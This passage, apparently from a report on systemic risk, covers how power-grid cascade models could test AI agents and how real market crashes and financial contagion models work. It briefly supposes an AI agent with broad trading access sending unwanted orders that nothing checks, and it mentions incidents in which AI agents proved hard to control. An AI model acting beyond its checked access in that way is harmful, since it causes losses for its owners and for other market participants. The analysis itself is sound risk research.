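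The measures showed the same broad trends. For example, removing important nodes did more damage than removing random ones. But for individual simulations in the 40 areas, the correlation between blackout size and connectivity loss (the share of power stations that an average node can no longer reach) was only 0.48. Many failures with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

The choice of which nodes to protect also depended on the measure. Judged by blackout size, the most important nodes were those carrying the most power. Removing ten of them blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten carrying the least. An earlier topological study, which had attracted attention from government and the media, had claimed that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate harm. The 5% figure is good evidence against acting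 on that claim, although Hines and colleagues' model is also a simplification.

Topological models may still be useful for studying blackout statistics. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai* (2020) found that a DC model and the Motter–Lai model produce distributions of blackout sizes with several features in common. This is consistent with Hines and colleagues, because two models can produce similar distributions while identifying different substations as dangerous. An assessor deciding where to let an AI agent act needs a model that correctly identifies the dangerous substations.

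### Putting AI agents into the simulation

A modeller can test an AI agent by letting it act after the flows have changed but before overloaded lines disconnect. In the example, cutting 20 megawatts of demand at that point would keep the other 100 megawatts supplied. If the agent misread the overload and cut nothing, all 120 megawatts would lose supply.

Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the power-network contests, is the usual starting point. Marchesini and colleagues explain that it calculates AC flows and limits how fast generators can change output and how soon a disconnected line can be reconnected. Under the contest rules described earlier, a run ends when any customer loses power, so Grid2Op can measure how long an agent avoids a blackout but not how large the blackout would have been.

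The five-minute steps are the other restriction. In Ohio in 2003, an agent limited to them would have had about 12 chances to act between the loss of the first line and the fourth. In Spain in 2025, it would probably have had none, because only 27 seconds passed between the disconnection at Granada and the loss of the last link to the rest of Europe.

Measuring blackout size requires a simulator that keeps running after customers lose power. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) is a step towards this because it treats a cascade with several stages as a reinforcement-learning task. It reports that an agent trained on 14-node and 118-node grids was effective.

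A test of whether agents make cascades worse could work like this:

1. Draw at least 1,000 sets of initial failures, including some with several failures at once.
2. Run each set with no controller, with a fixed rule and with the agents.
3. After each recalculation, give the agents measurements with realistic delays and gaps, and let them act.
4. Record the lines and demand lost at each stage, and compare r and the largest blackouts across the three versions.
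5. Repeat with different shares of the agents using the same policy, meaning the same learned rule for choosing actions.

Step 5 matters because sharing a policy can make large losses far more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose 100 agents each control a 10-megawatt battery, and each policy has a 5% chance of wrongly disconnecting its battery after an unfamiliar fault. An average of five batteries then disconnect per fault, however many agents share a policy. If all the policies fail independently, more than 15 batteries almost never disconnect at once. If all 100 agents share one policy, usually none disconnects, but one fault in 20 disconnects all of them, a loss of 1,000 megawatts. If half the agents share a policy, one fault in 20 disconnects at least 50 batteries.

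No published grid experiment seems to have varied this share. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested several agents in Grid2Op with random line outages, but the agents had a central coordinator and the grids had 5 and 14 nodes. Batteries and chargers with different owners have no such coordinator. Policies from different companies may not be independent if the companies trained them on the same data or in the same simulator. A modeller should therefore check how often the policies make the same mistake after the same fault, instead of counting companies.

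### What the models leave out

The DC approximation fixes the voltage, so a DC model could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, in which high voltage disconnected one plant after another. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni and colleagues, 2016) lists voltage instability and loss of synchronism alongside overloads as ways for a cascade to spread. An AC model like Grid2Op's can calculate voltages, but it will not reproduce such a cascade unless it includes the settings at which plants disconnect.

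Many models also simplify protection systems and human operators. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) points out that OPA doesn't let the same line fail twice in one cascade. Real lines often reconnect and fail again. Operators can stop a cascade by cutting demand, or they can miss it, as they did in Ohio when their alarms failed. Data centres that switch to backup power need their own models, and few exist yet.

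### How researchers check the models

The most convincing way to check a model is to compare it with real outages. The 2015 paper did this for OPA with records from western North America. *Validating the OPA Cascading Blackout Model on a 19402 Bus Transmission Network* (Carreras, Reynolds Barredo and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with a much more detailed model of the same grid. These checks cover the statistics of many cascades, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about a particular line.

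Comparing models can show how much the results depend on the software. In *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) ran several methods on one test grid. They found common trends but also discrepancies, and concluded that an engineer's choice of tool could affect the recommendations.

Recent papers often use "validation" in a weaker sense. The 2026 model with the logistic curve is described as validated after simulations on a 39-node test grid, as is the 2025 cascade-control agent after simulations on two test grids. These simulations show that a method runs and gives plausible results, but they don't compare it with real cascades. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation. It ranks lines by how much demand is lost after wind brings them down,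 but it sets overload limits using relative thresholds instead of the utility's own line ratings.

With this level of validation, a cascade model is better suited to comparing two controllers on the same grid and faults than to predicting how often that grid will black out. Even the comparison can mislead if the controllers affect something the model omits. For example, a controller that switches off lightly loaded lines could look harmful in a DC model, which omits voltage, because it leaves fewer routes for the power. In Spain, switching off such lines might have helped to keep the voltage down.

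## Learning from real market crashes

An exchange logs every trade with its time and the accounts on both sides, so investigators can reconstruct some market crashes almost second by second. The best-documented cases show four mechanisms through which automated trading has set off or enlarged a sudden price movement:

| Mechanism | What happens | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded positions | Many funds hold the same assets, so one fund's selling causes losses at the others and makes them sell too | Quantitative funds, August 2007 |
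| Selling without regard to price | A seller keeps going however far the price has fallen | The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 |
| Vanishing liquidity | Market makers withdraw, and each trade moves the price further | The Flash Crash, and US government bonds on 15 October 2014 |
| Software error | A faulty program sends orders that nobody wanted | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |

### Crowded positions in August 2007

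Between 6 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds reported record losses. Most of them were market-neutral. They bought shares that their models ranked as cheap and sold short those ranked as expensive, meaning they borrowed the shares, sold them and bought them back later. When the whole market falls, such a fund loses on the shares it owns but gains about as much on its short sales, so it should be fairly safe in a crash.

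Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, collect some of the losses from press reports. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. They attribute the losses to a large fund or a bank's trading desk that had to raise cash or cut its leverage quickly, probably because of trouble in an unrelated market. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back those it had shorted, which raised theirs, so every fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both. Some of these funds then had to cut their own leverage, and their trades pushed the same prices further, a chain of forced selling known as a fire sale.

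Khandani and Lo estimated when the selling happened by simulating portfolios built from five well-known formulas, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to a company's book value. The value-based portfolios lost money steadily through July. The simulations suggest a burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August and a longer one from the market open on 6 August until 13:00. From 8 August, market makers also seem to have risked less money, which made the remaining sales more damaging.

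Portfolios of this kind rebounded strongly on 10 August. This fits the explanation, because forced selling moves prices without changing what the companies are worth. But funds that had sold their positions on 9 August to satisfy their lenders missed the rebound, which made their losses permanent.

The evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, and they asked readers to be sceptical of their hypotheses. Still, company news does not easily explain the timing of the losses and the rebound, and a Goldman Sachs study they cite found signs of the same selling in Japan and Europe.

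The funds' own risk models gave little warning. Khandani and Lo's earlier paper on the episode, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, quotes Goldman's finance chief describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed, nobody would expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the models must have been wrong about the risk. Rothman, an analyst at the time, gave the plausible explanation that the models did not account for quantitative funds becoming an asset class of their own, with their own contagion.

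Five textbook formulas were enough to trace the episode, so explaining it does not require a learning system. The funds' real models are secret, and some may have learned from data. Either way, competing firms ended up with similar holdings because they searched for profit in the same market data. An assessor who only checks whether firms share software or a supplier would miss this kind of correlated behaviour.

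### Selling without regard to price on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled markets that day. By 14:30, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

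| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owns |
| 14:41–14:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, sell about 2,000, and the price falls 3% in four minutes |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
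| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 14:51 | The mutual fund's program finishes selling |
| About 15:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The mutual fund group's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. This would have been reasonable if high volume had meant plenty of buyers, but on 6 May much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. If every contract it sold changed hands k times in the next minute, the program would sell another 0.09k contracts in response. Its loop gain would therefore exceed 1 once k passed 11. Nobody has published the real value of k. The program had no limit on price or speed, so only the size of the order was certain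 to stop it.

In an earlier sale, the same fund group combined manual trading with several algorithms that also considered price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, it sold the same number in 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because market conditions differed, but it suggests that the choice of a very simple rule mattered a great deal.

Other investors were selling too. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45, while all investors who were reducing their positions had sold more than 80,000, net of what they bought. Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reported that some traders doubted the official explanation.

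#### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined every regular E-mini trade from the main session on the day of the crash and the three main sessions before it. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for 29% of trading volume on the day of the crash. They concluded that these traders amplified the crash but did not cause it.

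These traders rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Once they had bought about 3,000 as the market fell, they started selling. They also tended to take the last few orders at a price just before it changed. On the three calmer days, they did 34% of the buying that used up waiting offers, but bought 58% of the last 100 contracts before a price rise. In a calm market, this only brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. When prices are falling fast, it can speed up the fall and make it riskier for slower market makers to stay in the market.

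The researchers could not measure how much this cost market makers, because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results came out. Their comparison still matters for anyone testing a trading agent, because it showed that the fast traders behaved much the same on 6 May as on the days before. A test in calm conditions would have found little wrong with them.

#### Why liquidity vanished and came back

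At 14:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the morning's level. The selling had also spread to individual shares, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares at the same time.

Many market makers' systems paused trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. The pause was a sensible precaution for each firm, but as with Virginia's data centres, many firms withdrew at once, and the market lost buyers and sellers when it needed them. Some firms came back with wider gaps between their bids and asks, and others left the market completely. Sell orders then met token bids that market makers had posted only to satisfy exchange rules, and some shares traded at a penny. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst and briefly lost about $1 trillion in value,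 according to CNNMoney (2010). The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 levels.

A circuit breaker, a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far, triggered the five-second pause. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. During the first six of those minutes, the mutual fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts at nearly three times its earlier average rate while the price rose. The loss of buyers was therefore at least as important in the crash as the program's selling.

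The selling program followed a fixed rule. Some of the other traders could have used machine learning, since trading records identify accounts but not the methods behind them. Neither investigation's findings depend on whether they did.

#### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

Five years later, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader working from his parents' home near Heathrow, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Large fake sell orders make it look as though many people want to sell, so real buyers lower their bids or hold back. The CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15*, from April 2015, alleged that his program had run for more than two hours just before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini.

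Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he also admitted in a civil settlement to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the Flash Crash. The same release states that a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

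Critics accept that he broke the law but not that he caused the crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, points out that he had done the same thing thousands of times. The CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* lists tens of thousands of attempts over five years. This is good evidence that his spoofing was not enough to cause a crash by itself. It may still have contributed, because spoofing that is harmless on most days can do damage when few buyers are left.

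Any contribution Sarao made was probably fairly small, since his $200 million in fake orders was about a tenth of the $1.9 billion that the mutual fund's program had actually sold by 14:45. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because fake orders work by influencing other traders. Sarao meant to distort prices, but that doesn't mean he wanted a market-wide crash. The case therefore resembles the false bank report described earlier, in which a deliberate act set off more harm than its author had planned.

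### A software error at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million in one morning because of a mistake in installing software. The details come from the SEC's order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program at fault was a router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The failure had been building up for years:

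1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left its code in place.
2. In 2005, it moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, it installed new code that reused the old on-switch for Power Peg. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August, customers' orders reached that server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.

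While handling only 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. This left Knight owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there as well. Staff could see the unwanted holdings growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen couldn't stop orders.

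The error affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%. But it did not turn into a wider crash, probably for four reasons. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly balanced, so they put little net pressure on the market as a whole. The faulty code was in one firm's router, so the bad orders stopped when Knight disconnected it. Most of the loss fell on Knight, so it did not force other firms to sell. And the orders reflected no news about the companies, so other traders had little reason to keep prices at the distorted levels.

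Knight itself came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and merged with another trading firm the following year. If several brokers had used the same router from one supplier, the first two of those protections might have failed. Knight's code did not use machine learning, but an AI agent with the same access could do similar damage if, as with Knight's router, nothing compared the orders it sent with the orders it had received.

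### Vanishing liquidity on 15 October 2014

US government bonds, known as Treasuries, trade in one of the world's most liquid markets. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell sharply and recovered within 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. Staff from the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other public bodies studied data on individual firms' trades and found no single cause.

The morning had begun with slightly disappointing retail sales figures at 8:30. The yield fell by 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in 25 minutes, although past surprises of that size would suggest a fall of about 2. The stranger movement came an hour later:

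| Time | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| 9:33 | 2.02% |
| 9:39 | 1.86% |
| 9:44 | 1.99% |

Because yields fall as prices rise, this was a price jump of roughly 1.4% that then mostly reversed. The yield's range for the whole day was 37 basis points. Only three days since 1998 had a wider range, and each had a major policy announcement.

The investigators tested several explanations. Leveraged investors who had bet on rising interest rates were closing those bets, which may explain the strong reaction at 8:30. But positions changed only modestly during the 12 minutes, and the investigators found no unusually large trade. A surge of cancelled orders had slowed the futures exchange just before 9:33, but they could not establish whether this mattered.

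They did find very little liquidity. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the order book for the ten-year bond was at about 20% of its average depth for the year, while trading volume during the 12 minutes was 6 to 10 times normal. As in 2010, heavy trading concealed a shortage of waiting orders. Fast automated firms that traded with their own money kept their bids and asks close together but offered smaller quantities. Banks widened the gap between theirs, and *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15* (Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues) reports that they intermittently withdrew their offers to sell.

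The price began to fall back at 9:39 while trading continued, so recovery does not always require a halt. Banks' share of trading in the ten-year bond rose from 21% to 34% as the price came down, which may have helped. It is still unclear what caused either the original jump or the reversal.

It is also unclear whether any learning system was involved, because the investigators classified firms by type of business, not by how their programs made decisions. The automated firms made most of the trades, both buying and selling, but this alone doesn't show that their software caused the movement.

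### Leveraged funds in 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) describes the most recent episodes. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections, as investors reconsidered the scale, pace and cost of AI investment. Some hedge funds made the fall larger by selling as they cut their leverage. The Bank's similar judgement about French government bonds, mentioned earlier, is based on what market participants told it.

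In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds made falls in share prices larger. These funds promise a multiple of an index's daily return, such as twice the gain or loss, and have to sell after a fall to keep that multiple, even if their managers aren't worried about the market. As in 2010, the selling happens however low the price is, but in this case many investors know roughly when it will happen and can trade ahead of it.

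Spillovers to other markets were limited in all these episodes, but the Bank warned that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could make investors sell other assets, including government bonds. A full recovery was less likely than in 2007 or 2010 because part of the fall in AI shares reflected lower expectations of the companies' earnings. Such a fall can last after forced selling has ended.

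### Whether AI agents have caused a market crash

In the Bank's account of the 2026 fall in AI shares, investors were selling AI companies, and leverage, rather than AI itself, amplified the fall. The Bank also mentions recent incidents that show how hard it is to control AI agents, including several agents working together, but it discusses them as operational and cyber risks rather than as causes of these price falls.

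None of the investigations into the 2007, 2010, 2012 and 2014 events traced them to a learning system. This is strong evidence that a learning system did not cause the Knight failure in 2012, because the regulator examined the code. The evidence is weaker for the other events, because a record of trades does not show how a program chose them.

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described AI agents that choose and carry out their own trading strategies as a future risk. He understood that firms were using deep learning to look for trading signals and then putting the signals into simpler, more predictable algorithms. In the Bank's 2026 survey, few firms had or planned agents that execute trades, which suggests that such agents were still uncommon in Britain.

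Keeping the final step simple would help prevent an error like Knight's, but it offers less protection against crowding. If several firms' models find the same signal, their simple algorithms will still buy and sell the same things, as the quantitative funds did in 2007. Hall suspected that neural networks would make trading more correlated over time, because firms would converge on the best design and the same data. He acknowledged that the market might instead remain as diverse as it is today. Experiments in which language models trade together have begun to test this.

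Investigators would need the same kinds of records and the same counterfactual test to attribute a crash to an AI agent as they would for a blackout. A claim based only on fast or unusual price movements should carry little weight, because bond prices moved in both ways in 2014 and five public bodies could not find the cause.

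## Modelling how losses spread through markets

Models can estimate how much worse a crash would have been if twice as many funds had followed the same selling rule, which records of the crash can't show. The basic model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A fire sale in numbers

A fund holds £100 million of shares. It owes £90 million, and the other £10 million is its own money, or equity. Its leverage, the value of its holdings divided by its equity, is 10, and the fund trades to keep it at 10.

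If the share price falls 1%, the holding is worth £99 million and the equity £9 million, so leverage rises to 11. To get back to 10, the fund has to sell £9 million of shares and use the money to repay debt, which leaves it with £90 million of shares. If the sale lowers the price by 0.5%, the fund loses another £0.45 million. The first loss was £1 million, so the loop gain is 0.45. In a less liquid market, where the same sale lowers the price by 1%, the gain is 0.9.

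In general:

gain = (λ − 1) × k × H

Here λ is the fund's leverage, k is the fractional fall in price for each £1 million sold, and H is what the fund still holds after selling, in millions of pounds. The fund sells £9 of shares for every £1 it loses, rather than £10, because the price fall has already reduced its holding by £1. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) derives a similar formula and notes that leaving out the −1 overstates the gain. With the same £100 million of shares but a leverage of 5, the gain in the less liquid market would be only 0.42.

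A second fund with the same shares, leverage and rule doubles the selling in each round, and so doubles the gain:

| | A £9 million sale lowers the price by 0.5% | A £9 million sale lowers the price by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One fund | Gain 0.45, total loss £1.8 million | Gain 0.9, total loss £4.1 million |
| Two funds | Gain 0.9, total loss £4.1 million each | Gain 1.8, total loss £9.1 million each |

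The totals include the first £1 million and assume that k stays constant. In the worst case, an initial price fall of 1% grows to about 18%, and each fund loses 91% of its equity. A risk model of either fund alone would have predicted a loss of 41%.

The gains in the table apply only to the first round. As the funds shrink, they have less left to lose money on, so even a gain that starts at 1.8 drops below 1 by the third round of selling. For a starting gain of 0.9, the formula from the petrol example would give a loss of £10 million instead of £4.1 million, because it assumes the gain stays constant.

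In practice, k changes too. Kohli uses a square-root rule, under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, and this limits large fire sales. But liquidity can vanish in a crisis, as it did in the Flash Crash, so an assessor who measures k on a calm day will underestimate the gain.

Selling early can be sensible for one firm but harmful to the whole market. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) describes a model in which banks that sold assets to restore their leverage made the system less stable than banks that did nothing until they were insolvent. In another model from the same review, two sets of rules meant to protect lenders also made the market less stable when leverage was high, because more funds had to sell at the same time, although they made it more stable when leverage was low.

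A fund can follow a leverage target with a fixed rule, without using AI. AI would make a fire sale worse if it led more funds to sell at the same time or made buyers withdraw.

### Losses that spread through debts

Banks also lend to each other, so one bank's failure can leave others short of money. The Eisenberg–Noe model works out who gets paid when some banks can't repay in full. Each bank pays everything it owes if it can. Otherwise it pays out all it has, in proportion to its debts:

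pᵢ = min(Dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is what bank i pays, Dᵢ is what it owes, eᵢ is its cash from outside the group, and sⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. Each payment depends on the others, so a computer finds the banks that default, recalculates the payments and repeats until no more banks default.

Suppose bank A has £40 million and owes £60 million to B and £40 million to C. B has £10 million of its own and owes C £50 million. A can pay only 40% of its debts, so B gets £24 million and C gets £16 million. B now has £34 million, too little to pay C in full, so it defaults as well. Compared with what they would have had if A had paid in full, B is £20 million worse off and C £40 million. Together they lose £60 million, the amount that A failed to pay.

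The model therefore moves losses around without increasing them (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017, *Network models of financial systemic risk*). A later version adds the costs of default, such as selling assets quickly at a low price. If each failed bank loses 10% of its assets this way, B and C lose about £67 million between them.

DebtRank allows losses to spread before anyone defaults. It assumes that when a borrower loses some share of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same share. Suppose banks X and Y each have £10 million of equity and have lent each other £6 million. If X loses £1 million, or 10% of its equity, Y writes down its loan to X by 10%, or £0.6 million. That is 6% of Y's equity, so X writes down its loan to Y by 6%, or £0.36 million, and so on. Each loss is 0.6 times the one before, so the gain is 0.6, and the losses add up to £2.5 million.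 If the banks had lent each other £12 million, the gain would have been 1.2, and the losses would have grown until a bank failed.

For a whole network, the model puts each loan, divided by the lender's equity, into a matrix Λ. The largest eigenvalue of Λ is the factor by which losses eventually grow from one round to the next. *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015) showed that a shock dies out if this eigenvalue is below 1 and causes at least one default if it is above 1, however small the shock is. This version of the method lets a bank pass on losses repeatedly. The original method let each bank do so only once, which could understate losses where banks lend in loops.

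They applied the model to 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. The initial loss from a 0.5% fall in the value of the banks' outside assets grew by a factor of about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. These factors depend heavily on the write-down rule. A bank that has lost 10% of its equity can usually still repay its loans, and under Eisenberg–Noe, Y would have lost nothing from X's first loss. Later versions of DebtRank pass on less when the borrower's loss is small, which seems more realistic.

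The models also need data that outsiders rarely have:

| Model | How losses spread | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire sale | Falling prices | Each firm's holdings, leverage and selling rule, and how far sales move each price |
| Eisenberg–Noe | Unpaid debts | Each debt between two banks, and each bank's cash from outside |
| DebtRank | Falling value of loans | Each loan between two banks, and each bank's equity |

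Bardoscia and colleagues knew only how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total, so they generated 100 plausible networks that fitted the totals. Fire-sale models can sometimes be built from published accounts alone. *Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) shows how to estimate spillovers between banks from balance-sheet data.

Studying one channel at a time can make a system look safer than it is. Caccioli describes a stress test of Austrian banks in which neither unpaid debts nor fire sales caused large cascades alone, but together they could if the banks held similar enough assets. Few direct checks against real failures exist. One fire-sale model, based on the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks, had some success in identifying which banks failed between 2008 and 2011.

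### Simulated markets and their validation

An agent-based model simulates individual traders, each with its own rule. Their orders set the price, the new price affects their next orders, and crashes can arise without any outside news. Many models include traders who buy when a share looks cheap and others who follow trends. Some also let traders switch to whatever has recently been profitable:

share using strategy h = exp(βΠₕ) / Σⱼ exp(βΠⱼ)

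Πₕ is the recent profit from strategy h, and β is how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. If one of two strategies earned 1 and the other 0, 73% of traders would choose the more profitable one when β is 1, and 99% would when β is 5. When β is high, nearly everyone can switch at once, and prices can become chaotic. AI agents that quickly copy profitable strategies would behave like traders with a high β, even if they started with different strategies.

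Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, warn that researchers often confuse calibration with validation. Calibration means adjusting a model until it fits known data, while validation means testing it on something it was not adjusted to fit. The right test depends on what the model is for:

- A model meant to explain markets should reproduce known patterns, such as the frequency of extreme price changes. This is weak evidence, because many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.
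- A model meant to forecast should predict data that its builders set aside, and do so at least as well as simpler methods.
- A model meant to test a policy should also reproduce the effects of past policies, and its traders should change their behaviour when the rules change.

Of six models that Choi and Choi classify in detail, only one had been tested by forecasting new data, and it modelled the whole economy rather than a market. A model calibrated to detailed E-mini data reproduced the Flash Crash after its builders added a large selling program, and the results suggested that vanishing liquidity was the main cause. This agrees with the official investigation, but the builders chose the day and the trigger. Running the same model, unchanged, on ordinary days and other crashes would be a harder test.

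#### A model of AI financial advice

Kohli, an independent researcher, built an agent-based model of AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents are formulas, not language models. Agents with the same provider have similar views on which stocks to buy, and many also follow automatic rules to sell when prices become volatile or losses grow. The underlying stock prices come from real daily returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022.

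In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading lowered prices by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Agents that checked risk every day and traded at once caused falls roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by advisers that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly on different days.

Market-wide selling did not increase when more agents used the same provider. Differences of opinion mostly moved money between shares, while the automatic selling rules moved it out of the market. Sharing a provider mattered when the provider made a mistake. The same false signal lowered the market by up to 1.05% if it reached a dominant provider used by about 80% of agents, but only 0.19% if it reached one of ten equal providers.

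Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when AI agents share a model, adding more agents does not dilute the risk of a shared fault. They describe their numbers as illustrative. Kohli's simulation helps clarify this broader claim. It suggests that a shared model is dangerous mainly because of this risk, and that shared selling rules can cause trouble even if every model is working properly.

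Kohli also tested whether early data could forecast later selling. A measure based on the size of the agents' trades, market volatility, price impact and loop gain explained 56% of the variation in later selling across simulated markets that he had set aside for testing. It still explained 56% without loop gain, so in this model the size of the agents' simultaneous trades mattered much more than the feedback that followed. Because this out-of-sample test used only simulated markets, it doesn't validate the model against real ones.

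### Whether faster AI makes crises worse

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their account, every firm must choose after a shock whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A firm does best by predicting what the others will do and doing it first, and AI could predict and act sooner than people can.

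In this model, staying in the market always costs c and pays b only if there is no crisis, while running has a payoff of zero. The market has a resilience θ between 0 and 1, and a crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches θ. Nobody knows θ exactly. An undecided trader treats every possible share of runners as equally likely, so the chance that the market survives is θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. Traders therefore run when θ is below c/b. If staying costs 3 and pays 10, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below 0.3.

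To add speed, the model lets AI agents always get out in time, while people who try to run succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of traders that are AI agents, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.18 without AI, 0.24 if half the traders are AI agents and 0.30 if all are. A market with a resilience of 0.2 would survive only in the first case.

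The term in square brackets is the largest share of traders who could get out. The danger in this formula therefore comes from faster exits, not from better decisions, and a fixed rule that always sold in time would have the same effect. The model also has no time scale, so it can't support the prediction that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. That prediction rests on the advantage of moving first. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cite the collapse of the investment firm Archegos, in which Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. This is good evidence that banks have a reason to want faster software, but it doesn't show what happens when they all have it.

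Danielsson and Uthemann's other main premise is that AI is least reliable in crises, when it matters most. Firms learn to trust it on ordinary days, but every crisis is different, and past data cannot show how other firms and central banks will react to the next one. The quantitative funds' losses in 2007, to which their risk models had assigned almost no probability, support this view. But people also have little experience of crises, so the fair comparison is between AI and the staff it would replace. Training AI on simulated crises might help, as training on grids with missing components helped the power-flow models, but only if the simulated traders behave like real ones.

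The two premises are also in tension, because the first assumes that AI finds the best response in a crisis and the second assumes that it often doesn't. An unreliable agent might stay when it should run, which would hurt its owner but help the market. Unreliable AI is most dangerous to the system when many agents make the same mistake, so the argument depends on how similar the agents are.

#### Faster reaction as a stabilising force

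Fast agents can also buy. If they bought enough in the fire-sale example to halve each sale's effect on the price, the gain for two funds in the less liquid market would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI may calm small disturbances. In their model, better information also reduces needless runs when the market is sound, but it makes runs more complete when the market isn't.

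Other models give mixed results. In one that Choi and Choi review, flash crashes became more frequent as the number of high-frequency traders rose, but in another, these traders were among the first to return to the market after a crash. Kohli replayed real crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, they sold early and started buying again before the bottom, which made the low about 1.5 percentage points shallower.

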